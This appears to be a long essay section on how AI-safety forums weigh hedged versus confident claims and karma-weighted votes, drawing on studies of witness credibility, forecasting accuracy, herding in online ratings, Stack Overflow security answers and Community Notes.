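LessWrong's public page of rejected posts would allow a better test. Researchers could draw a random sample and try to reproduce what the users described. The sample would need to be large, because even if they checked 300 rejected reports and found none that were true, as many as about 1 percent of all rejected reports could still be true, or some 95 out of 9,483. Researchers would also have to start soon after the posts came in, because companies update and withdraw their models.

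## Hedged and confident testimony

LessWrong's moderators sometimes reject a newcomer's post because it expresses no uncertainty. Elsewhere, listeners usually find confident speakers more believable, at least at first, than those who give hedged testimony, which states the speaker's uncertainty in words or as a probability.

### The confidence heuristic

Listeners tend to assume that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. The students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One gave moderate probabilities and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident.

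In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought the advisers had made. Yet an adviser who gives a stock a 95 percent chance of rising makes the same call as one who gives it 70 percent. The first sounds more knowledgeable, but both are right if the stock rises.

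The heuristic is often sensible, because people are usually surer of things they know well. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, it should matter most for judgments that are hard to explain, since the listener then has few arguments to compare. Many reports about AI are like this, including a tester's feeling that a new model is slightly off. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* adds that trusting confident people may be justified when they share the listener's goals, but that anyone who fakes confidence can exploit this trust. On complex issues, experts may also hold back while people with a superficial understanding feel certain.

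### When a confident speaker makes a mistake

Confidence can backfire once listeners learn of an error, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half the versions the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left.

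Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the testimony contained no error, but less credible when it did. A prosecution witness who made an error but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. They first favoured the confident witness, then switched when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

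A 2008 follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that listeners also care whether a speaker had good reason to be confident. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) repeated this test online with 108 people and added a new version with 109 others. Two witnesses identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one was sure. In the first version, both were wrong, and participants later learned that the passenger had an identical twin. In the second, both were right, but camera footage showed that neither could have seen the man's face. The table shows how many participants believed the confident witness at each stage.

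| What participants knew | Witnesses wrong, with a good excuse | Witnesses right, by luck |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony alone | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the identification was correct | 22% | 74% |
| What the witnesses could have seen | 63% | 49% |

The twin only partly excused the confident witness. His credibility, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell from 4.4 to 2.7 after the error and recovered only to 4.1. The unconfident witness's ratings hardly moved in either version. Being unsure of something that turned out to be true did not hurt him, so hedging was safer for his reputation.

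Even a lot of feedback does not fully correct how listeners weigh advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in accuracy, in average confidence, and in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial and adjusted their reliance on each adviser, but they still gave too much weight to their own judgment and made poor use of what they had learned about the advisers. Telling them each adviser's characteristics did not remove these errors.

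A speaker who makes a confident prediction about next year's AI models may lose credibility if the prediction is clear enough to test and turns out to be wrong. Someone who is certain that AI will eventually kill everybody, or that it never will, can benefit from sounding confident for decades without that risk.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

A speaker can express uncertainty about their own judgment, as in "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win," or about the event itself, as in "the Cubs have a 57 percent chance of winning." Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested the two separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and either rated the advice or chose between advisers.

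Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure". But they did not mark down advice for giving a probability or a range of outcomes, or for calling one team "more likely" to win. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice. One exception, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

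One likely reason is that a listener who hears "I am not sure" can't tell whether the adviser is ignorant or the game is hard to predict. A probability of 57 percent suggests that the adviser has studied the game and found it close.

Something similar holds for facts about the present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others saw the figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement.

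Across four such experiments, verbal statements lowered trust in the number by about half a standard deviation, and ranges lowered it by about a seventh of one. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Adding a range made the figure seem less certain without measurably reducing trust in it.

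Readers barely noticed the word "estimated" as a sign of uncertainty, and they judged a range twice as wide as the original to be no more uncertain. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that reactions vary between countries. All these experiments measured whether people trusted a statement without testing whether that trust was justified. But they give a speaker who is worried about AI little reason to fake certainty, and some reason to give a number rather than a vague warning.

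### Epistemic status notes and personal probabilities

AI safety communities go further than the participants in these studies by also welcoming "I am not sure", a statement that makes an ordinary adviser less credible. Many posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum open with an "epistemic status", a short note on how confident the author is in what follows. Members also hedge in passing. One began an EA Forum comment by offering "some (weakly-held) points of skepticism".

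A note such as "Based on six months of daily use, but I haven't read the research" is more helpful than "Fairly confident" to someone deciding whether to believe a hands-on user, because it describes the evidence rather than the author's feelings. It suggests that the author may be reliable about what the model did but not about whether anybody had seen it before. The witness experiments also support this kind of note, since participants cared more about whether a witness's confidence fitted the evidence than about whether the witness happened to be right.

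Members also often state their beliefs as probabilities, including the probability of doom. Estimates of doom are hard to compare because one person may mean human extinction this decade and another may mean a permanent loss of control at any time. Participants in the tournaments that have collected estimates of extinction risk at least answered the same question.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, writing that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His estimate does not distinguish between current and later systems, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) also reports that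 he considers the risk from current models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves.

The statement specifies an outcome and a period, and it separates present models from future ones. This separation makes it more informative but also harder to refute, because several years without that outcome would not count against it if models were still like today's.

"More than 10 percent" sets only a lower limit, so it fits a belief of either 11 or 60 percent. Those forecasts would receive Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.36 if the decade passed safely. The limit is also easy to lose in retelling. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the words "more than", but Maxwell's headline dropped them, which turned a minimum into a point estimate. Maxwell's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which does not appear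 in the post it quotes.

Hubinger's estimate caused alarm, but it was hedged, leaving up to a 90 percent chance that AI will not kill everyone by 2036. Marcus spoke more confidently when he replied that AI is not going to kill all humans. A listener who relied only on the confidence heuristic would side with Marcus, and a forum member who simply preferred hedged claims would side with Hubinger, in both cases without examining the reasons.

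### Whether hedging tracks accuracy

The best evidence comes from forecasters who explain their predictions. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can give probabilities for world events and justify them in writing. They kept 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people and ranked the forecasters by Brier score, comparing each person with others who had answered the same questions so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. They then compared the writing of the best 500 and the worst 500.

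The best forecasters expressed uncertainty more often and used more tentative words. Their justifications were nearly 50% longer, quoted outside sources more often, used more numbers and less emotional language, and referred to the past more. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were associated with greater skill, while "it will be" and "will continue to" were associated with less.

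A language model trained on these texts correctly classified forecasters as being in the better or worse half about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At that accuracy, being classified in the better half multiplies the odds that someone belongs there by about 1.9 (65 ÷ 35). Hedging was only one of many clues available to the model, so hedging alone should usually change a reader's estimate by less.

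Zong and colleagues got a different result when they looked at forecasts by the same person. They used notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings, and compared each forecast's error with that analyst's usual error. The more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that any one person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. The analysts who hedged more tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.24), but with 19 analysts this could easily be chance.

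If they are right, a hedge is most informative to readers who know how the speaker usually talks. In its August risk report, for instance, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research as low but said it was less confident of this than before. That drop in confidence deserves more attention than the "low" rating. When a newcomer posts for the first time, readers have no earlier statements to compare it with.

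Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, also used computer analysis to study written explanations. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the two features that best predicted accuracy in this earlier research were the use of comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases, and dialectical complexity, or how far a writer takes opposing considerations into account. One forecaster on Good Judgment Open used a comparison class to give Kim Jong Un a 5 percent chance of visiting Seoul by a certain date, because no North Korean leader had set foot there since the Korean peninsula was divided.

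Both features appear in the reasoning itself, and an author can't create them by adding "I could be wrong" to a finished text. They also show why extinction estimates are so hard to assess. Humanity has never faced a superintelligent machine, so an estimate can rest only on loose comparisons with events such as the arrival of earlier technologies or the extinction of other species, and people disagree about which comparisons are relevant.

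A speaker's stated probability may deserve more attention than their tone. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study that tried to predict events from people's forecasts. The most useful information was how extreme a probability was and how far it was from the group's average, followed by the language of the explanation.

### Scoring a confident and a cautious speaker

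Confidence deserves a reward when the speaker has earned it. Imagine that one speaker gives every event on a list a 90 percent chance, and another gives the same events 60 percent. If a share *f* of the events happen, their average Brier scores, for which lower is better, are:

confident speaker: 0.01 × f + 0.81 × (1 − f) = 0.81 − 0.80f

cautious speaker: 0.16 × f + 0.36 × (1 − f) = 0.36 − 0.20f

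The scores are equal when 0.45 = 0.60f, or f = 0.75, so the confident speaker does better only if more than 75 percent of the events happen.

| Share of events that happen | Confident speaker (90%) | Cautious speaker (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

At 70 percent, the confident speaker is closer to the truth on seven events out of ten but still has the worse score, because the three misses are penalized so heavily. An audience that only counted who came closer more often would choose the wrong speaker.

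The dividing line is always halfway between the two forecasts. Someone who gives every disaster in a set a 10 percent chance will beat someone who gives each 1 percent only if more than 5.5 percent of them happen.

### How hedging fails

Some hedges make a claim impossible to refute. For example, "AI may become extremely dangerous in the coming years" is consistent with almost any future. Words such as "likely" are not much better on their own, because people interpret them very differently. Adding an epistemic status note such as "low confidence" doesn't fix such a claim, because readers still can't tell what the author would count as being wrong.

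People can also hedge to hide alarm rather than to express doubt. In Coxon's account, many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, a cautious public statement from an AI company is weak evidence of how worried its staff are.

Exact numbers have the opposite weakness, because they can look calculated when nobody did a calculation. Hubinger's post doesn't show how he reached 10 percent, so a reader who disagrees cannot tell whether to argue about the speed of progress, the chance of solving alignment or the path from a hostile system to extinction. Even experienced forecasters often have little time to work out their reasons. The EA Forum post *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that nearly all tournaments have 30 or more questions, so spending ten hours on each would take at least 300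 hours. Some forecasters reported spending longer preparing a talk about a forecast than they typically spent on a tournament question with large prizes.

A commenter objected that written reasons take effort to produce, and that bare numbers can be enough when their source has a good record, as with weather forecasts. This is a fair point about proven forecasters answering familiar kinds of question. But nobody has a record of predicting extinction, so readers have to judge those estimates mostly by the reasoning behind them.

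People can also copy hedging to show that they belong. A newcomer who learns that moderators expect uncertainty has a reason to express some, whether or not they feel any, and a language model can add it on request. The witness experiments suggest that this does the writer little harm, because nobody penalized an unsure witness who turned out to be right. Readers can partly guard against it by comparing several posts by the same author. If every post has the same modest caveat, the caveat doesn't help readers tell the author's solid claims from the guesses.

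Nobody seems to have published a study of whether hedged posts earn more votes on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Careful authors may both hedge more and write better posts, so researchers would need to compare vote totals for hedged and unhedged posts by the same author. A cleaner test would be to randomly show members a post with or without an epistemic status note and ask how they would vote. To find out whether the votes were deserved, researchers would also have to check which of the posts' claims came true.

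## Reputation-weighted voting and accuracy

Once moderators have approved a newcomer's first post, other members' votes largely decide how many people see it. LessWrong and the EA Forum both use reputation-weighted voting, so votes from members with more karma count for more. The reasoning is that people who have written things others valued are probably better judges of what is worth reading. If they are also better judges of what is true, a high score is a useful signal for readers who can't check a post's claims.

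### How the forums count votes

Members earn karma from other people's votes on their posts and comments. They can cast a normal vote with one click, or a strong vote by holding the button down. The table shows some of the weights from jimrandomh and others' guide to voting on LessWrong. The EA Forum has used the same scale for strong votes, according to *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*.

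| Voter's karma | Points for a normal vote | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Vote weights grow much more slowly than karma. A member with 500,000 karma has 500 times as much as a member with 1,000, but their strong vote is worth less than three times as many points. Few people get near the top of the scale. When *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* listed the EA Forum's leading members, the first had 16,729 karma, so no strong vote there was worth more than 9 points.

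Authors also vote for their own work by default. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced that each comment would start with a normal upvote from its author, while posts would still start with a strong upvote. Under that rule, a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts with 10 points and a newcomer's post starts with 1.

### Three votes against nine

In 2025, EA Forum members debated whether the weight of a vote should depend on karma. One of them imagined a comment that receives nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7:

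(9 × 2) − (9 + 8 + 7) = 18 − 24 = −6

Nine of the twelve voters liked the comment, so equal votes would have given it a score of +6. Its actual score is negative, which makes it less visible. The nine don't know that they are the majority, so they have no reason to switch to strong votes.

The member who made up the example worried less about the weights than about letting people choose when to use strong votes. A person with 100 karma who makes every vote strong adds 3 points each time, while a veteran who sticks to normal votes adds only 2. Several high-karma members of LessWrong said they had used strong votes less as their own became more powerful, and one thought it unethical to exaggerate their voice by using them. This restraint leaves more influence to people who use strong votes freely. In 2018, when LessWrong was testing strong votes, a member warned that a limit that depends on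 good faith rewards whoever ignores it.

One proposed remedy was to count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when deciding whether to hide a comment. In the example, only the downvote worth 9 would keep its full weight and the other two would count as 2 each, so the comment would score 18 − 13 = +5 and stay visible.

### The best weight for a vote

Unequal votes can make a group more accurate. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in how well they can identify the right way to reach it. They proved that the best rule for such a group is always a weighted majority vote, as *Ranking of weighted majority rules* explains, provided that the group knows how often each member is right. If a member is right with probability *p*, the best weight is:

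weight = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if a question has a yes-or-no answer, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and people vote independently. A "yes" from someone who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A "yes" from someone who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies them by 9. A "no" divides the odds by the same factor that person's "yes" would multiply them by. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the total weight of the "yes" votes minus the total weight of the "no" votes is the logarithm of the final odds. The group should therefore choose the answer with the higher total.

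Weak judges can make a group more accurate than its best expert if their votes carry the right weight. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of a group with two experts who are each right 90 percent of the time and three amateurs who are each right 60 percent of the time. If one expert decides alone, the group is right 90 percent of the time. With a simple majority vote, this falls to 87.7 percent because the amateurs can outvote the experts. With the best weights, it rises to 92.7 percent, since the experts decide when they agree and a majority of the amateurs decides when they don't.

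The formula gives zero weight to someone who is right half the time and negative weight to someone who is usually wrong, so their vote counts for the other side. Neither forum lets a member's weight fall below 1.

It also shows how much more accurate veterans would have to be to deserve their present weights. A strong vote is worth 10 points from a member with 25,000 karma and 2 points from a member with 10 karma. If the newcomer is right 60 percent of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, this five-to-one ratio is correct when the veteran's odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which means being right 88 percent of the time. The table gives the required accuracy for other cases.

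| Votes compared | If newcomers are right 55% of the time | If newcomers are right 60% of the time | If newcomers are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal votes, 2 to 1 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Strong votes, 10 to 2 | 73% | 88% | 98.6% |
| Strong votes, 16 to 1 | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The ratio for normal votes is plausible on many subjects. The five-to-one ratio might suit a question that newcomers find almost impossible and veterans find fairly easy. The largest ratio would suit very few questions, and forecasts about AI least of all, because nobody gets 96 percent of them right.

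The weights don't have to be exact, at least in a small group. In Shapley and Grofman's example, the group makes the same decisions whether an expert's vote counts for 1.6 times as much as an amateur's or more than 20 times as much. This is a good defence of a rough scale like the forums', as long as the people at the top are the better judges.

Voters who copy one another are a bigger problem. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people who tend to vote alike as a single voter, weighted by how often the group is right. Suppose five veterans always follow the same friend's opinion and each give a comment 10 points, while 20 newcomers judge it independently and each subtract 2. The forum shows a score of 50 − 40 = +10. If the veterans counted as one voter with a weight of 10, the score would be −30.

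### What karma measures

Karma is a poor substitute for *p*, partly because it rewards volume. Someone who writes 500 comments that earn 2 points each has as much karma as someone who writes five posts that earn 200 each, and the total doesn't show how often either person's claims were true. Karma also measures the quality of people's writing, which may have little to do with how accurately they vote.

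Popularity also distorts karma scores. Two EA Forum staff members pointed out that the ten posts with the most karma in 2022 were all about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Almost every reader has an opinion about the community, but few can judge a technical post about, say, randomised trials. Most votes are upvotes, so a subject that attracts more voters usually earns a higher score. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes also scores the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

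Voters usually consider more than whether a post is true. The EA Forum's guidelines suggest upvoting things that are useful or add to the conversation, and they advise against strong votes based on agreement or disagreement alone. A member who follows them might upvote a well-argued post that is probably wrong.

Weighted voting can also be self-reinforcing, because members with more karma have more power to give karma to people they like. Suppose a forum has two factions with 67 and 33 members, and everyone upvotes only their own side. If all votes are equal, the larger faction's comments score about twice as much as the smaller faction's. If the weight of a vote were proportional to karma, members of the larger faction would soon have twice as much karma each, and their comments would score four times as much as the smaller faction's, then eight times as much.

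The forums' actual scale prevents most of this. If members of the two factions have 5,000 and 2,500 karma, their strong votes are worth 8 and 7 points, so the scores are 536 and 231, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The feedback adds little to the larger faction's existing advantage. The member who described the problem suggested reducing it further by basing a person's weight on the number of different people who had upvoted them, minus the number who had downvoted them.

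### The case for and against weighting

Supporters think weighted votes protect a forum from crowds. On sites with equal votes, a popular post attracts strangers, whose votes can swamp those of regular members. Weighted voting also makes fake accounts less useful and gives newcomers time to learn a forum's norms before they can change them. One LessWrong developer considered it the most helpful thing they had worked on there, though still messy. An EA Forum member who defended the system said they usually agreed with the negative scores they saw on posts. This is weak evidence, since someone who shares the voters' tastes would agree with their scores even if those scores were wrong.

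Critics fear that the system entrenches views that are already popular. One EA Forum member said that after they took an unpopular side in a heated dispute, people downvoted their older writing too, which reduced their voting power. The forum forbids mass downvoting, but a few scattered votes are hard to detect. Defenders replied that well-argued controversial posts still do well, and that the members with the most karma disagree with one another. Those members include staff of effective altruism's main organisations as well as Oliver Habryka, one of those organisations' strongest critics. This partly answers the charge of groupthink, at least on internal disputes. But members can disagree fiercely about everything else while sharing a basic belief about AI risk, and people who found the voting unfair may have left before the debate.

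The complaint most relevant to credentialed outsiders is that karma favours people with time to spare. One EA Forum member objected to having about 3.5 times the voting weight of Jobst Heitzig, an academic who was too busy with a successful career to build up a long history on the site. The member compared the system to a long job interview, which favours applicants whose time is worth less. Another replied that Heitzig was not typical of people with little karma. Both could be right, and a forum could give most newcomers little weight while making an exception for known specialists on their own subject, but the present scale doesn't allow this.

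One member proposed giving everyone the same voting weight once they had earned enough karma to show that they were not a troll, which would take only a small amount. This would keep much of the protection against fake accounts but drop the claim that someone with 25,000 karma is a better judge than someone with 1,000. On the available evidence, that claim is the weaker part of the case for weighting.

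### Agreement votes and EigenKarma

Since 2022, both forums have let people vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. Voters now use ordinary votes to show, roughly, whether they want to see more comments like it, and agreement votes to show whether they accept its position. Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma. When LessWrong tested the system, one member insisted on keeping agreement votes out of karma, because otherwise people would have a reason to say only uncontroversial things.

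Comments with high karma and low agreement may be the most interesting ones for a reader trying to judge a claim. Such a score suggests that regular members found the comment worthwhile but thought it was wrong. It can help an outsider's argument get attention in a community that rejects its conclusion.

The numbers are still hard to interpret. Agreement votes also come in normal and strong forms, so the total can make it unclear how many people voted. On one comment, ten people agreed and one disagreed, but the displayed total was 19. One member found it discouraging to see +8 for karma and −9 for agreement without knowing how many people had voted on each. Some doubted that members would keep karma and agreement separate when voting. An agreement vote records what the voter believes, which may be no more accurate than an ordinary vote.

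A different proposal would let readers choose whose votes count. In early 2023, volunteers presented EigenKarma, a prototype that replaces the single public score with a separate one for each reader. When a reader upvotes someone, the system treats this as a small sign of trust and passes some of that trust on to the people that person has upvoted. Even a million votes from strangers make no difference to a reader who doesn't trust them or anyone connected to them.

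In a simplified version, a reader has given 60 percent of their upvotes to Ana and 40 percent to Ben. Ana has given half of hers to Carla, and Ben has given her a quarter of his. Carla's score for this reader is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.4, although the reader has never come across her. This resembles Goldman's suggestion that a novice who has found one reliable expert can partly trust the people that expert recommends.

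EigenKarma would let a reader who values academic knowledge start by trusting a few academics, even if they spend little time on the forum. But a reader who starts by trusting unreliable people will get scores that reinforce the mistake. Critics also pointed out that a newcomer whom nobody trusts would be invisible, and that anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see whom that person trusted.

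### Karma and later reviews

Both forums have asked members to vote on which old posts proved most valuable. LessWrong's first annual review covered roughly 75 posts from 2018. A member who compared the results with the posts' karma found a correlation of 0.355, so karma accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in the review votes. Excluding one post that had received many downvotes because of who wrote it, the correlation rose to 0.425 and the share to 18 percent.

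The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much less clear above that, possibly because a high score attracts more readers and votes whatever the post's quality. LessWrong had also introduced strong votes partway through 2018, so karma from different months was not strictly comparable. But the review covered only posts that members had already singled out as good, and it is harder to predict differences among good posts than to tell good posts from bad ones. Karma might therefore have predicted quality better across all the posts of that year.

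*Karma Police* compares karma with the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which members could give each post a score from −9 to +9. It looks for the review's top 150 posts among the 371 posts with the most karma, adjusted for the smaller number of voters in earlier years. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47. But more than half of these 150 posts were not among the 371, and all of the missing posts were given a karma rank of 1,000. The correlation therefore depends partly on a made-up rank, and the true ranks could have produced a higher or lower correlation.

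The author thought karma did reasonably well but favoured broad, accessible posts over specialised criticism. One suggested replacement would rank posts using only the votes of about 50 chosen accounts. Another would let people bet on which posts would do best in the next review and rank posts by the odds. Betting would at least reward people for looking ahead, but they would be predicting what members will value rather than what is true.

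The main limit of both correlations is that they compare the community's first opinion with its later opinion, and many of the same people supplied both. LessWrong originally planned to restrict the 2018 vote to members with at least 1,000 karma, which would make the two groups even more alike. A popular post built on a false assumption that most members share could do well when it appears and again years later. The review gives people time to notice mistakes, so it is better than no test, but it can't show that high-karma posts are more accurate.

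### How early votes affect later ones

A score is also less informative if people vote for things because others already have. In 2012, gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* tested whether the first comment on a LessWrong post affected the post's karma. After publishing a post, gwern flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, with a generic reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The account did not vote. A few other authors took part, and gwern recorded each post's karma about a month later.

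The eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. Much of the difference came from one extremely popular post, without which the first group's average falls to 33. A statistical test that compares ranks, so that a single huge score can't dominate, gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. With only 17 posts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it neither establishes herding on LessWrong nor rules it out. Readers did downvote the empty criticism. The negative comments averaged about −6 karma, while the positive ones stayed near zero.

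*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a much larger experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly altered the initial ratings of some of the 101,281 comments in the study, according to MIT News. Because the comments were chosen at random, the groups were otherwise alike, and any later difference in votes came from the altered rating.

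The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than an unaltered one. These comments ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but other people corrected them, and Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers found little sign that the altered ratings drew in a different kind of voter, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

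Herding occurred for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, information technology or general news. AI risk touches on several of these subjects, so it is hard to guess how strongly the result applies to it. Duncan Watts, known for earlier research on social influence, told MIT News that the effect might also reflect a generally positive mood on that site.

If LessWrong's voters behaved the same way, a comment that would have ended with 20 points might end with 25 because of one early vote. The experiment did not test weighted votes, and an early strong vote worth 10 points might have a larger effect or make readers suspicious. The formula for the best weights assumes that voters decide independently, so it could be unreliable if early votes influence later ones. One remedy would be to hide a comment's score until the reader has voted, an option LessWrong's developers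 have discussed.

### Evidence from question-and-answer sites

Some technical question-and-answer sites let researchers compare users' reputations with their outside credentials, or even with the correct answer. In *Predicting the Perceived Quality of Online Mathematics Contributions from Users' Reputations*, Tausczik and Pennebaker (2011) studied MathOverflow, where mathematicians discuss research problems. They collected 953 questions and 1,213 answers posted around May 2010. For each person who posted, they recorded the points earned from earlier votes on the site and the number of papers published in mathematics journals.

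The two kinds of reputation overlapped only moderately, with a correlation of 0.38. Each helped predict how many votes a contribution would receive, even when the researchers accounted for the other, and they were about equally useful. This suggests that a forum loses information if it ignores either one. For example, a forum that counted only points would treat a newcomer with 50 papers the same as a newcomer with none.

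Tausczik and Pennebaker's measures of reputation explained about 40 percent of the variation in votes for questions but only 7 percent for answers. They think this is partly because people who post answers are already a select group. The typical answer came from someone with 233 points, compared with 11 for a question. Among such people, one clever idea may matter more than overall standing. This fits Burgman and colleagues' finding that status poorly predicted which specialist would be right. Authoritative wording was also associated with more votes for questions, but not for answers.

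However, this study also used votes as its outcome. Many voters on MathOverflow can check a proof, so their votes probably track truth better than votes on a forecast about AI. But they could also see each author's points and often a real name, so the study can't show whether well-known authors wrote better answers or got more votes for equally good ones.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined answers about computer security on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. They chose answers containing Java code that appeared in similar form more than once on the site, then labelled each answer as secure or insecure using rules from earlier research rather than votes. Of 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45 percent) were insecure.

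Votes did not separate secure answers from insecure ones. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones, but the difference was not significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers raised the average, while typical answers scored about the same. The person who asks a question can also mark one answer as accepted, and 45 percent of accepted answers were insecure, the same share as overall.

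In one common case, a programmer's app refuses to connect to a server because it can't confirm the server's identity, and someone posts code that tells the app to trust every server. The error disappears, so other people with the same problem upvote the answer, even though it removes the identity check that protected them. Most of these voters can see that the code works but have no way of noticing that it is unsafe. Some other answers became insecure only after they had collected votes, when researchers broke the methods they used.

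Reputation predicted which answers were secure a little better than votes did. Stack Overflow calls people with at least 20,000 points "trusted users". Of the 208 answers they wrote, 71 (34 percent) were insecure, compared with 47 percent of everyone else's. Fischer and colleagues conclude that reputation fails to identify trustworthy advice on security. That is a sensible warning to someone about to copy the code, since a one-in-three chance of a security hole is far too high. But reputation is still some evidence of security. Trusted users wrote about 17 percent of the secure answers and 11 percent of the insecure ones, so by Bayes' rule, learning that a trusted user wrote an answer should multiply the odds that it is secure by about 1.6.

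Even this modest advantage could justify a large difference in weight. If people voted as reliably as they wrote, trusted users would be right 66 percent of the time and others 53 percent. Because 53 percent is barely better than chance, the formula would then give trusted users' votes about five times as much weight, close to the forums' ratio of 10 to 2. But this result is very sensitive to the others' accuracy. If they were right 58 percent of the time, the best ratio would be about two to one. A forum therefore can't choose good weights without measuring how accurate its members are.

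Expertise also failed to carry over between subjects. One author with 17,700 points, an expert on Android phones, posted nine pieces of insecure code, apparently without realising it. AI forums have a similar weakness, because a member who earned most of their karma writing about charity or decision theory has the same voting weight on a claim about cybersecurity.

### Agreement across opposed groups

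Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, takes a different approach. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, but a note doesn't appear publicly just because most raters like it. It also needs support from people who usually disagree. The system works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings, without asking about their politics, using a model of this form:

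expected rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term is large when a note appeals to people who share its viewpoint. Because this term accounts for partisan support, the helpfulness term mainly reflects support that a shared viewpoint can't explain. A note appears only if its helpfulness term is high enough.

A forum using this method might have 80 members who worry about AI catastrophe and 20 who are sceptical. All 80 worried members like comment A, and no sceptic does. Comment B is liked by 60 percent of each group. Ordinary voting ranks A first, with 80 upvotes to B's 60. If the two viewpoints are +1 and −1 and the other terms are set aside, a comment's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two groups' approval rates. B then ranks first, with 60 percent to A's 50, even though the sceptics are outnumbered.

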